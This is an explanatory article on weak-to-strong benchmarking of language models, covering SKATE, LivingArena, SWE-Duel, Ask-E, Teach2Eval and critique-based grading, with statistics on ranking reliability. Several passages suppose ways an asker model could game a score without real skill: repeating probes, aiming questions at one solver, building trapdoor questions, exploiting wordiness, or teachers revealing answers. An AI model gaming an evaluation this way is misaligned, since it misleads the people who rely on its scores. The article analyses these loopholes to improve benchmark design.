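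The askers made little use of information about their opponents, however. Gould and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt. The most basic gave the asker no information about the game so far, and the fullest gave it every puzzle along with every player's success rate. The choice of prompt made only a small difference to how the askers adapted and hardly any to the ranking. Gould and colleagues suggest that the models weren't yet good enough strategists to use the information, but caution that the prompts may have failed to bring out the behaviour they wanted.

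Newer models seem to make more use of such information. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models questioned one another in pairs on subjects from mathematics to linguistics, and each asker saw how its opponent had done on earlier questions. The next question stayed in the same subject 20% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 4% after a correct one. The weaknesses tended to show up with other askers too. When a solver had failed in a subject in its first two games against one asker, it failed 18% of other askers' later questions in that subject, compared with 4% where it had shown no such weakness.

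This kind of targeting might help a weak asker find a strong model's gaps, but it makes rankings harder to interpret. In *LivingArena*, unlike in step 2 of SKATE's central test, two solvers facing the same asker get different questions.

### Why easy questions stop working

A weak model's questions will mostly be easy for two much stronger models, so both will get nearly everything right. The Rasch model, which predicts success from ability minus difficulty, shows how much harder this makes it to rank them.

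Take two solvers with abilities 3 and 4 and give them questions of difficulty 0. The weaker solver scores about 95% and the stronger one about 98%. For n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of a correct answer. Researchers commonly treat a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. At difficulty 0, the true difference of 2.9 percentage points reaches that mark with about 280 questions. At difficulty 3.5, halfway between the two abilities, about 30 are enough.

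| Question difficulty | Weaker solver's score | Stronger solver's score | Questions needed | Questions needed if both lose 2% of correct answers to slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 38% | 62% | 30 | 31 |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 52 | 57 |
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 280 | 450 |
| −2 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2,000 | 10,700 |

These are minimum numbers, because when the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. To detect the difference 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly twice as many questions, about 570 at difficulty 0 and 60 at difficulty 3.5.

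The last column adds slips unrelated to difficulty, such as giving a correct answer in the wrong format. If both solvers lose 2% of their correct answers this way, it hardly matters for questions near their level, but it makes the test more than five times as long for very easy questions.

If only one solver slips, the ranking can be wrong no matter how many questions there are. At difficulty 0, the stronger solver will score lower if it alone loses more than 3% of its correct answers to slips. A ranking based on scores of 95% and 98% may therefore reflect how often each solver slips as much as its ability.

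SKATE tells askers to write puzzles that they would solve 60% to 80% of the time, which can make the puzzles too easy to rank much stronger models. If we ignore guessing, these puzzles are 0.4 to 1.4 units below the asker's own ability. Separating solvers of abilities 3 and 4 would then take about 400 to 1,100 puzzles from an asker of ability 0, but four askers can write at most 200 in 50 rounds. SKATE asks each puzzle many times, which reduces the effect of luck. But when a model reliably solves one puzzle and reliably fails another, only more puzzles will improve the estimate.

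Weak askers can still be useful because their questions vary in difficulty, and the hard ones provide most of the information about which solver is stronger. If an asker's typical question has difficulty −2 but one in ten has difficulty 3.5, then 300 questions will include about 30 hard ones, which could be enough to separate the two solvers. The researchers would have to identify the hard questions using answers from models outside the comparison.

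Writing more questions is also cheap. All the experiments in the SKATE paper cost less than $500 in total. But because of the similarity filter, an asker may run out of new puzzles long before it has written 2,000.

### What happens with newer models?

SKATE's puzzles are a poor fit for current systems because a model that can run code solves them trivially. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this and say the task suits only language models without tools. They also acknowledge that they tested few models and that predicting a program's output covers only some of what models can do. Two tournaments from 2026 use newer models and other tasks. Neither repeats SKATE's central test, but both include results for questions written by weaker models.

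In *LivingArena*, each of the ten models wrote questions in 360 rounds and answered them in another 360. Three other models checked each question before the solver saw it. The weakest solver was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which got 65% of its questions right. When it wrote the questions, its opponents answered wrongly in 3.1% of rounds, which is about 11 wrong answers to roughly 285 valid questions, spread over nine opponents. Some of the 11 probably came from GPT-5.2, which ran with its reasoning switched off and got only 67% right overall, so there are very few wrong answers to rank the top models by.

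Even with all ten models writing questions, the best solvers scored close to 100%. GPT-5.5 got 98.6% right, DeepSeek V4 Flash 97.6%, and the fifth-placed model 96.0%. Each model answered around 300 valid questions, so GPT-5.5's lead is less than one standard error over second place and about two over fifth. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because it was the most effective asker, and only the other models had to answer its questions.

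*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with tools by using a task in which solvers are supposed to run code. The asker adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The solver reviews the change but isn't told about the bug, and wins if its revised version passes a set of tests, some of them hidden. A task counts only if the asker can first find and repair the bug itself in a fresh session, with only the information the solver will get.

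To see how the asker's ability affects the tasks, Minn and colleagues compared three successive versions of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. (Xu and colleagues make a similar comparison between newer and older askers in mathematics.) Each version wrote 12 to 14 tasks, which the other two versions and an outside model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then tried to solve. These are the solvers' failures:

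| Asker | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (oldest) | 1 of 12 | – | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 | – | 1 of 13 |
| GLM-5.3 (newest) | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 | – |

The newest version's tasks were much harder than the older versions' tasks, which couldn't be used to rank the solvers. On those older tasks, GLM-5.3 failed 2 of 25, DeepSeek failed 1 of 25, and the two older GLMs failed 1 of 25 between them. If anything, the newest GLM did slightly worse than its predecessors, but differences of one or two tasks are too small to be meaningful.

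This fits the ceiling calculation, but 25 tasks were unlikely to separate solvers that succeed more than 90% of the time. A few hundred tasks from the older versions might separate them. Minn and colleagues report that the tasks from GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 cost $15.27 in total, or about 59 cents each, so writing 280 would cost around $165. Running the solvers would cost more, and the tasks would need to come from more than the 15 small projects they used. Still, this would be an affordable way to test directly whether many easy tasks can replace a few hard ones.

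To keep out impossible tasks, *SWE-Duel* requires the asker to repair its own bug, but this also means that no bug can be much harder to find than those the asker can find itself. Minn and colleagues expect this to become a problem as the best models get closer in ability. They suggest telling the model in the checking session that there is a bug, or what type it is. The asker would still have to show that a repair is possible, but it could hide bugs that it wouldn't have found unaided.

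SKATE could drop the requirement that askers solve their own puzzles, because Python supplies the answer either way. A weak asker could then write puzzles far above its own level, but it would need to find ones that are hard for an interesting reason. A puzzle like 137 to the power of 25 could easily become a test of long arithmetic. Dropping the requirement is harder for other tasks. Gould and colleagues suggest that models could also set one another theorems to prove in the proof-checking system Lean. But if no solver succeeds, the theorem may be either hard or false. Requiring the asker to supply a proof first would rule out false theorems, but the asker could then set only questions it can answer.

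## How can weaker models' answers grade a stronger model?

SKATE scores a strong model on its answers to questions, whereas Ask-E, which Pratt and colleagues published in August 2026, scores it on writing questions that exactly one of two solvers gets right. The solvers can be much weaker than the asker because they only have to answer.

### Why Ask-E uses two solvers

The asker has to write a question that one of the two solvers can answer and the other can't, so Pratt and colleagues think the asker must understand the solution. With a single solver, the task would be trivial. The asker could ask for 2 + 2 to get a right answer, or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to get a wrong one.

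If they are right, a high score shows that the asker could solve these questions itself. But the questions are no harder than the better solver can manage, so the argument shows only that the asker is at least about as capable as that solver. Only experiments can show whether the better of two much stronger askers will get the higher score.

Another way to find out how hard a question is would be to try it on someone. Teachers can tell from the marks on old exams alone which questions some students get right and others get wrong. Ask-E lets its askers test their questions this way to some extent.

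### A session from start to finish

Each session has five steps:

1. The program picks two solvers, which the asker knows only as Model 1 and Model 2.
2. In each of four probing rounds, the asker writes a question and both solvers answer it. The asker sees their answers and a short summary of how each solver got there. The solvers don't remember earlier rounds.
3. The asker writes its final question.
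4. Both solvers answer the final question once. A third model, the cross-check solver, answers it three times. If its three answers agree, they become the reference answer. If they disagree, the session fails, which happened in no more than 1% of cases.
5. The session is a success if exactly one solver matches the reference answer.

The calibration rate is the share of an asker's sessions that succeed.

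In the session that Pratt and colleagues print in full, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for Ministral 3B and Qwen3.5-27B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so Qwen is nine times as large as Ministral. Both solvers found the remainder when 2023 to the power of 2023 is divided by 100 (67), the tenth term of a sequence (4181) and the average number of die rolls needed for two sixes in a row (42). They disagreed on the third question, which was to count the eight-letter sequences of A, B and C in which B never directly follows A. Qwen correctly answered 2584, while Ministral answered 1393.

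For its final question, Gemini asked for the number of six-letter sequences of A, B, C and D with the same restriction. If $S_n$ is the number of allowed sequences of length n, one can add any of four letters to a sequence of length n − 1, and then has to subtract the cases in which this puts a B after an A:

$$S_n = 4S_{n-1} - S_{n-2}$$

This gives 4, 15, 56, 209, 780 and finally 2911. Qwen got 2911 and Ministral got 2397, so the session was a success.

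Gemini worked out the solution in a private draft before it sent the question, which fits the argument that askers need to understand their questions. But Gemini only had to vary the third probe to write that question. The prompt also allows an asker to repeat a probe as its final question, which it can do without knowing the correct answer. If two solvers give different answers to a question with one correct answer, they can't both be right, so an asker could repeat any probe on which the answers differed and hope that one of them was correct.

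### What the five askers scored

The solver pool has 20 models. Seventeen are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and have 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are Gemini Flash models, the smaller and faster versions of Google's Gemini. The 20 solvers form 190 possible pairs, and each asker had ten sessions with every pair, or 1,900 sessions per asker.

| Asker | Calibration rate |
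|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

With 1,900 sessions, each rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly first, the next two are tied, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

Pratt and colleagues also ran the askers at different reasoning settings, low for the Gemini models, high for DeepSeek and off for the Qwen models. The two Qwen askers also belong to the solver pool, so in a tenth of their sessions they wrote questions for a copy of themselves. Many of the solvers are larger than Qwen3.5-4B, so in its case weaker models aren't grading a stronger one.

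Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, which gave it a wide gap in ability to target. It did worst when both were large, where its questions were usually too easy. The weaker askers also failed mostly by writing questions that were too easy.

An asker could do fairly well by always writing questions of the same medium difficulty, which would fall into many of the gaps. To test for this, Pratt and colleagues compared the questions each asker wrote for a weak pair (Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B) with those it wrote for a strong pair (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They measured the difficulty of each set by how often Qwen3.5-2B failed its questions. The strongest askers wrote much harder questions for the strong pair, while the weaker askers wrote similar questions for both. So the strongest askers adjust to their solvers when the pairs are this far apart,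 but the test doesn't show whether they can tell apart two pairs of similar strength.

To measure how well Gemini does without probing, they also had it write 50 questions with no information about the solvers, and all 190 pairs answered them. The calibration rate was only 16.3%, and both solvers were right in 81.7% of cases. Pratt and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from probing and fitting questions to the pair.

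That may overstate the effect of fitting questions to the pair. When both solvers get the first probe right, the asker has reason to write harder questions, which would help with most pairs. Giving each pair the final questions that Gemini wrote for other pairs could separate the two effects. If the rate stayed near 44.9%, most of the benefit of probing would come from harder questions in general.

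These 50 questions are the only fixed set in the comparison. Pratt and colleagues didn't try a human-written set, such as old competition problems, so we don't know whether Gemini's questions separate the solvers better than existing ones. The fairest comparison would let a simple program use the four probing rounds to choose from a large collection of human-written questions, picking easier ones after failures and harder ones after successes.

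The 16.3% also suggests how well an asker might do by repeating its probes. If each of four questions had a 16.3% chance of splitting a pair, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.837⁴, or 51%, of sessions. The true figure must be lower, because most of the splits came from pairs that included the weakest solvers, and a question that splits two solvers once may not do so again. Still, a program that repeats any probe on which the answers differ would be a useful baseline, because it requires no understanding of mathematics.

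### How often do two solvers split by luck?

A question counts no matter which solver gets it right, and each solver answers the final question only once. If the solvers succeed with chances p and q, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one succeeds is:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

| Solver A succeeds | Solver B succeeds | Exactly one succeeds | Share of these that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
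| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 11% | 92% |

If two equally good solvers each had a 50% chance of answering every question correctly, they would split, with exactly one of them right, on about 50% of the questions by luck alone. An asker that wrote such questions would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's split rate of 44.9%, although its questions would show no difference between the solvers. If the solvers' chances were 90% and 10%, they would split on about 82% of the questions, and the better solver would be right in nearly all of those splits.

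If one solver succeeds half the time, the result is 50% regardless of how the other does. An asker could therefore reach 50% by fitting its questions to one solver and ignoring the other, which undermines the purpose of having two.

Writing questions that a solver gets right half the time takes some skill, but not necessarily much mathematical skill. A solver's chances are hard to estimate from four probes, but an asker could set long multiplications and adjust the number of digits until the solver gets about half of them wrong. The cross-check rejects questions without a stable answer, such as coin tosses, but a multiplication would pass if the cross-check solver got it right.

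Length could make two solvers' results differ in another way. Each has a limit of 6,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for its final answer, and a solver that runs out usually counts as wrong. Pratt and colleagues defend this by arguing that unsure models tend to repeat themselves. But some models are simply wordier than others, and an asker might learn to exploit that.

Solvers' answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this variation typically adds more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions does.

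Pratt and colleagues give two reasons for counting a split in either direction. Counting only the stronger solver's wins would require knowing in advance which solver is stronger, and Ask-E is meant to work without that knowledge. Also, a solver that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular question. They found that the weaker solver won 75 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 successful sessions, or 8.8%. When one solver had under 4 billion parameters and the other over 8 billion, the weaker one won only 9 of 288, or 3.1%.

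The 8.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because chance alone would give the weaker solver less than half of the wins. Pratt and colleagues define the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers in the pair's ten sessions. Questions that both or neither get right don't affect the difference, so the weaker solver is the one that won fewer of the splits, the questions only one of them got right. Each pair had four or five splits on average. If these were all fair coin tosses, the solver that won fewer would still win about 31% of them.

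Even so, 8.8% is far below 31%. We would expect 8.8% if about 28% of the splits were decided by chance between equally able solvers and the stronger solver won all the others. Most of Gemini's successes therefore seem to reflect real differences between the solvers, but luck could account for a substantial minority.

This describes how Gemini behaved, and another asker could still get a high score through luck. To make that harder, the score for each pair of solvers could be the wins of the solver that won more often minus the wins of the other. This wouldn't require anyone to know which solver is stronger. Gemini's score would then be (853 − 2 × 75) / 1,900, or 37%. An asker whose questions gave both solvers a 50% chance of success would drop from 50% to about 18%. Asking every final question many times and scoring the difference between the solvers' success rates would be better still,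 but it would cost more.

The same calculation helps show how much room for improvement the benchmark has. Pratt and colleagues note that even the best asker, at 44.9%, is far from a perfect score, but 100% isn't a realistic target for solvers of similar ability. Under the Rasch model, even a perfectly placed question splits two solvers only 61% of the time if their abilities are two units apart, and closer to 50% if the gap is smaller. An asker can do better only by finding questions that suit one solver in particular. Nobody knows the highest achievable average over the 190 pairs, so it's hard to say how much the best asker could improve.

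### Does Gemini benefit from grading itself?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the top asker and the cross-check solver. The solver is a separate copy that receives only the final question, but it could still make the same mistakes as the asker. Pratt and colleagues therefore graded every session again, using one answer per question from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. No asker's calibration rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, and the askers' ranking stayed the same. Gemini's lead of over 7 points can't be due to grader bias in its favour unless Opus 5 has the same bias.

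This stability may be partly because the questions are fairly easy for both graders. A question too hard for both solvers fails anyway, so the cross-check solver only has to be about as good as the better solver. In weak-to-strong benchmarking, the grader can therefore be weaker than the asker, whereas in ordinary automatic benchmarks the model that supplies the answers has to be at least as good as the model being tested.

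Pratt and colleagues go further and say that the reference answer doesn't have to be correct. They compare this to an exam in which part of the class agrees on one answer and the rest give various others. The examiner could see that the question splits the class without solving it. That is true, but the session also counts as a success if the cross-check solver and the weaker solver make the same mistake. This does little harm if it is rare, but it would become more serious with harder questions, unless the asker can prove its answer by other means, such as private information.

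### Does practice at asking improve answering?

If writing separating questions requires the skills to solve them, training a model to write them should also make it better at solving problems. Pratt and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B. The solvers were 12 models that do no better than Qwen3.5-4B on maths tests, so it couldn't learn from a stronger model's answers. During training, Qwen3.5-4B's own answers also served as reference answers.

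The model received a reward of 1 for a question that exactly one solver got right, 0.2 if both did and −0.2 if neither did. The penalty was meant to discourage unclear questions, which both solvers usually get wrong. The model could also receive a bonus for successful questions that differed from recent ones. Pratt and colleagues repeated the 200-step training three times with different random choices.

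The calibration rate went up in all three runs. The next table gives the model's average accuracy over eight attempts per problem on four sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Problems | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% | −0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% | +3.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% | +1.0 |
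| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% | +1.0 |

Accuracy rose on three tests and fell on one. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1 to 2 points on three tests and stayed the same on AIME 2025.

Pratt and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 1.1 points, ranging from 0.7 to 1.4 across the three runs, and conclude that the gain is real. They say they pooled all 550 problems, but the figures match a plain average of the four tests, in which the 30 problems of AIME 2025 count as much as the 400 of IMO-AnswerBench. If every problem counts equally, the overall gain is 0.8 points, and the gains in the three runs are 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1.

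Chance could explain a gain of this size. The score before training is based on 4,400 answers, and random variation in the model's answers alone gives it a standard error of up to 0.75 points. All three runs are compared with this one score, so if it was slightly too low by chance, all three will look like improvements. Running the untrained model several more times would test this and take little compute.

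Even a real gain might not come from learning to place questions between two solvers' abilities. The asker drafts a full solution to every question it writes, so the gain could come from all that practice at solving problems. A useful control would be to train a second copy the same way, but with rewards that don't depend on how the solvers' answers divide.

### Grading a model by how well it teaches

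Researchers can also use weaker models' answers to grade a stronger model's explanations. More than a year before Ask-E, *Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 models on how much their advice helped four small "student" models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

They drew 15,000 questions from 60 existing datasets on knowledge, reasoning, reading and languages other than English. All questions became multiple choice, with wrong options taken from the mistakes of weak models. The student first answers alone. The teacher then reads the question and the student's answer, judges whether the answer is correct and writes some advice, and the student answers again. After three such rounds, the teacher's score is the average improvement of the four students:

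$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{students}} (\text{accuracy after three rounds} - \text{accuracy at the start})$$

Zhou and colleagues write that the teacher doesn't see the answer options, although the sample prompt in their appendix includes them.

| Teacher | Own accuracy on the questions | Students' gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.9% | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.2% | 9.8 |
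| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.2% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.9% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 1.9 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 57.1% | 0.9 |

Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy of all 26 models but ranked eleventh as a teacher. The small DeepSeek model improved its students three times as much as Gemma 2 27B did, although it answered fewer questions correctly.

To find out which ranking is better, Zhou and colleagues compared both with two public ones. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and LiveBench uses questions that its makers replace regularly. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The teaching scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena's maths ranking and 0.92 with LiveBench. The models' own accuracy on the 60 datasets had lower correlations, of 0.78 and 0.71.

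One explanation is that many models had seen the old datasets in training. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training six models on 3,000 correct answers to the test questions. Most got more questions right but became worse teachers, while the two strongest hardly changed. So memorised answers didn't help with teaching, which is an advantage over direct testing. But training a model on short answers might make it worse at giving advice of any kind, which could also explain the drop in teaching scores.

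It is less clear that the score measures teaching. The prompt lets the teacher guide the student "in any way you want", so the teacher can give away the answer. In one example, a student correctly adds up four people's cookies to get 298, but then picks the option 318. The teacher confirms the total and advises the student to look for 298 among the options. A teacher that does this needs to know the answer but doesn't have to explain anything. The score then indirectly measures the teacher's own accuracy, combined with how readily the student copies the answer.

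Telling the student that it is wrong could help too. With four options, a student that drops a wrong answer and picks another at random is right a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the best teacher, got students to correct only 21% of their wrong answers in the first round. A teacher that only said "right" or "wrong", and was always correct, might have beaten all 26 models. The real teachers' first verdicts were correct at most 76% of the time, and students can abandon a correct answer when told it is wrong. Differences in the scores may therefore largely reflect how well the models check answers.

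### How much do students gain just by trying again?

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran the comparison that Teach2Eval lacks. They used 13 open-weight models, each as both student and teacher, on four kinds of problems. A student had up to ten attempts and stopped once it was right. In one condition it received advice after each failure, and in another it just tried again. These are the average gains in percentage points between the first attempt and the last:

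| Problems | Trying again without advice | Advice from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths (Omni-MATH) | 20.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles (BBEH Linguini) | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 23.1 |

The gains without advice were 43% to 56% as large as those with it. The true percentages may be higher, because the "best teacher" is whichever one helped each student most. In Teach2Eval, retries probably contribute less, since students can also switch from a right answer to a wrong one. But Teach2Eval has no retry condition, so we can't tell how many of Qwen2.5-72B's 10 points came from its advice.

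Giving away answers seems easier to fix. Cupiał and colleagues told their teachers not to reveal the final answer. Another model checked the advice on two of the four kinds of problems and found revealed answers in at most 5% of cases.

Differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained only 1% to 12%. Teach2Eval can still rank teachers because it gives every teacher the same four students. But the size of a teacher's score depends as much on the students as on the teacher, so scores from different groups of students aren't comparable.

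Models that solved more problems weren't always better teachers, either. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers working with the same student, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its first attempt got the better result in 29% to 41% of cases. Teach2Eval's close match with the public rankings may depend on averaging over many questions and including models of very different strength.

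Grading models by weaker models' answers can rank a less capable model above a more capable one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off the written reasoning of 12 models at various points, and two small models tried to finish the problems from there. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but its reasoning was the second least helpful to the small models. OpenReasoning-32B scored 58%, and its reasoning was the second most helpful. Across all 12 models, accuracy and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.39.

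This doesn't directly contradict Teach2Eval, because the 12 models weren't trying to teach, and Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all of them had solved. Using only those problems removes most of a more capable model's advantage and leaves differences in how fully each model writes out its steps. But the same would happen in Teach2Eval if the teachers could answer every question. Their scores would then depend on how clearly they explain things to a small model rather than on what they can solve.

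The result also weakens one of Teach2Eval's robustness checks. Zhou and colleagues removed each of the four students in turn and found that the correlations with the public rankings hardly changed. But in the experiment by Roytburg and colleagues, the two small models produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90, and neither ranking put the most accurate models first. Agreement between weak models shows that they are responding to the same thing, but that thing may not be ability.

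With stronger students, Teach2Eval could test teachers on harder material. Zhou and colleagues found that advice helped most on medium-difficulty questions and less on harder ones, where two strong teachers are most likely to differ. A student with 1 billion parameters may be unable to use even excellent advice on a research-level problem. But Teach2Eval takes its questions and reference answers from existing datasets, so someone would again have to write harder questions for stronger students.

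## Who decides the right answer when no stronger judge is available?

An asker can defeat every solver without knowing much about any subject. It can ask "What number am I thinking of?", which no solver can work out because the answer is private. It can also start from the answer and build a question around it, as in the earlier example of asking for the prime factors of a large product. Such a question has a trapdoor, meaning that it is easy to create but very hard to answer without the secret used to create it. The asker knows the answer in both cases, so making it write the answer down in advance doesn't prevent either trick.

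The hidden number is useless for comparing solvers, because no solver can do better than chance. A good enough solver could answer the factoring question, but the asker shouldn't get credit for difficulty it didn't have to overcome itself.

Failure rates alone don't expose these tricks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of tasks for AI agents, describes a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks, which it calls "fake-hardness". A capable agent may still fail because the task leaves out necessary information or the program that checks the result is faulty.

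The simplest way to settle an answer is to compute it, as Gould and colleagues do in SKATE by running each puzzle's code. Ask-E relies on agreement between three attempts by a cross-check solver, and *MathDuels* uses a separate verifier model. But a program can produce the answers in only a few subjects, and a model that supplies or checks answers has to be good enough to handle the questions itself.

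### Building questions backwards without cheating

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) lets a weak examiner set hard questions for strong models by working backwards from a rule. The rule might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which a small model with about 14 billion parameters follows to produce a list. The solver sees Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and has to continue the list. Finding a rule can be much harder than following it, so the examiner doesn't need to be able to answer its own question.

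The method also tests for rival answers. A question is valid only if all the rules that fit the visible terms and are about as simple as the intended rule give the same continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this test because the next letter is c under the rule "the nth letter n times" but d under the rule "one a, then each later letter twice". "What number am I thinking of?" would also fail, because any number fits.

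Hernández-Orallo estimates a question's difficulty before anyone tries it:

$$\text{difficulty} = \text{bits needed to specify the rule} + \log_2(\text{tokens needed to follow it})$$

A rule needs fewer bits if the small model assigns its wording a high probability given the visible terms. Each extra bit doubles the search a solver might have to do. The twelve models tested did worse on questions with higher bit estimates, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

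This gives the examiner a range of difficulties, whereas someone multiplying ever larger primes would have to test the products on solvers to get one. But a model searches for the simplest rule and its rivals, and it can't try every possibility, so it may miss a rival. A solver that finds that equally good rule will then be marked wrong. The method also works only for questions in which the solver has to guess a rule from examples.

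### Letting an answer stand until someone proves it wrong

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, published by Marro and colleagues in February 2026, uses no reference answers. It counts an answer as correct if no critic can point to a specific error in it and prove the error to a judge. The method relies on one step of a proof being easier to check than the whole proof. Someone who couldn't certify a 50-page proof might still see that one step divides by zero.

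Critics can show that an answer is wrong if a reliable judge confirms an error they found, but they can't show that it is right. When they find no error, a better critic still might.

A game between an asker and a solver goes like this:

1. The asker writes a question and its own answer.
2. The solver may attack that answer or the question itself. If the attack succeeds, the question is out of the benchmark for every solver. This step is the feasibility gate.
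3. The solver answers the question or admits that it can't, in which case it loses.
4. The asker either accepts the answer, and the solver wins, or claims that something is wrong with it.
5. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each, and all the other models in the benchmark vote on it. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a person decides.

There are three kinds of claim. An *incorrectness* claim identifies an error in the answer, for instance with a counterexample. An *ill-posedness* claim identifies a flaw in the question, for instance by giving two reasonable readings that lead to different answers. An *obscurity* claim identifies steps that a judge would need but the answer leaves out. Without obscurity claims, solvers could win by being vague, because it is hard to prove an error in an argument nobody can follow.

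The asker, acting as critic, has to find the actual error. If the answer is wrong but the asker blames a correct step, the solver wins.

The feasibility gate stops the hidden-number question, since the solver can object that it doesn't contain enough information. The factoring question still passes, because the asker supplies the two primes and anyone can confirm them by multiplying. So the gate shows that the asker has an answer, but not that it could have found the answer from the question alone.

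### From games to rankings

To turn the results into scores, Marro and colleagues use the Rasch curve with a two-part difficulty:

$$P(\text{solver } b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i})$$

Here σ is the Rasch curve, β is the solver's strength, α is the usual difficulty of asker a's questions, and δ is how much harder question i is than usual for that asker (negative if it is easier). With β = 2 and α = 1, the solver wins 62% of the time on a question with δ = 0.5 and 82% of the time on one with δ = −0.5.

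In this model, a solver can also win by making a mistake that the asker doesn't notice, so an asker's α depends both on how hard its questions are and on how good it is at finding errors.

The experiment used eight models, four among the best available at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale) and four much weaker (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and GPT-3.5). Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 fields of mathematics. The four strong models succeeded in every field, GPT-4o in 37, Llama in 35, Phi-4 in 15 and GPT-3.5 in 8. Seven solvers answered each of the 271 valid questions, which gave 1,897 games.

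The strong models clearly outperformed the weak ones. The next table shows how many games each strong model lost as a solver. I converted these counts from percentages.

| Asker | Valid questions | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | – | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
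| The four weaker models together | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker models' 95 questions didn't separate the strong models at all. All 380 answers to them may have been right, or some may have been wrong without the weak askers noticing. We can't tell which from the results, because an answer gets no further check once the asker accepts it. Over the whole experiment, askers accepted 1,201 of 1,819 answers. If the strong models looked for errors in the answers that weak askers accepted, this would show how many errors the askers missed.

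Even among the strong models there were only 19 losses, 15 of them on GPT-5.2's questions, so there is little evidence for their order. The solver scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three recent mathematics competitions. But sorting the eight models into the stronger four and the weaker four, then ordering each group at random, would give an average correlation of 0.76.

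### Can weaker models act as judges?

The people who settled disputes had a Master's degree or a PhD in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and the work took about 90 hours. Marro and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would still work if the judges were much less capable than the models, so they had each of the eight models decide the 61 claims that people had decided in the main experiment.

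GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models, matched the human verdicts on 57 of the 61 claims, as did Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 matched them on 55 and DeepSeek on 53. When the team recalculated the solver ranking using a model's verdicts instead, at most two neighbouring solvers swapped places.

The stable ranking is weak evidence, because people had decided the outcome of only 44 of the 1,897 games, so a different judge couldn't have moved the ranking very far. People also judged 17 claims about the askers' own answers and whether a question was well-posed, which affects whether a question stays in the benchmark.

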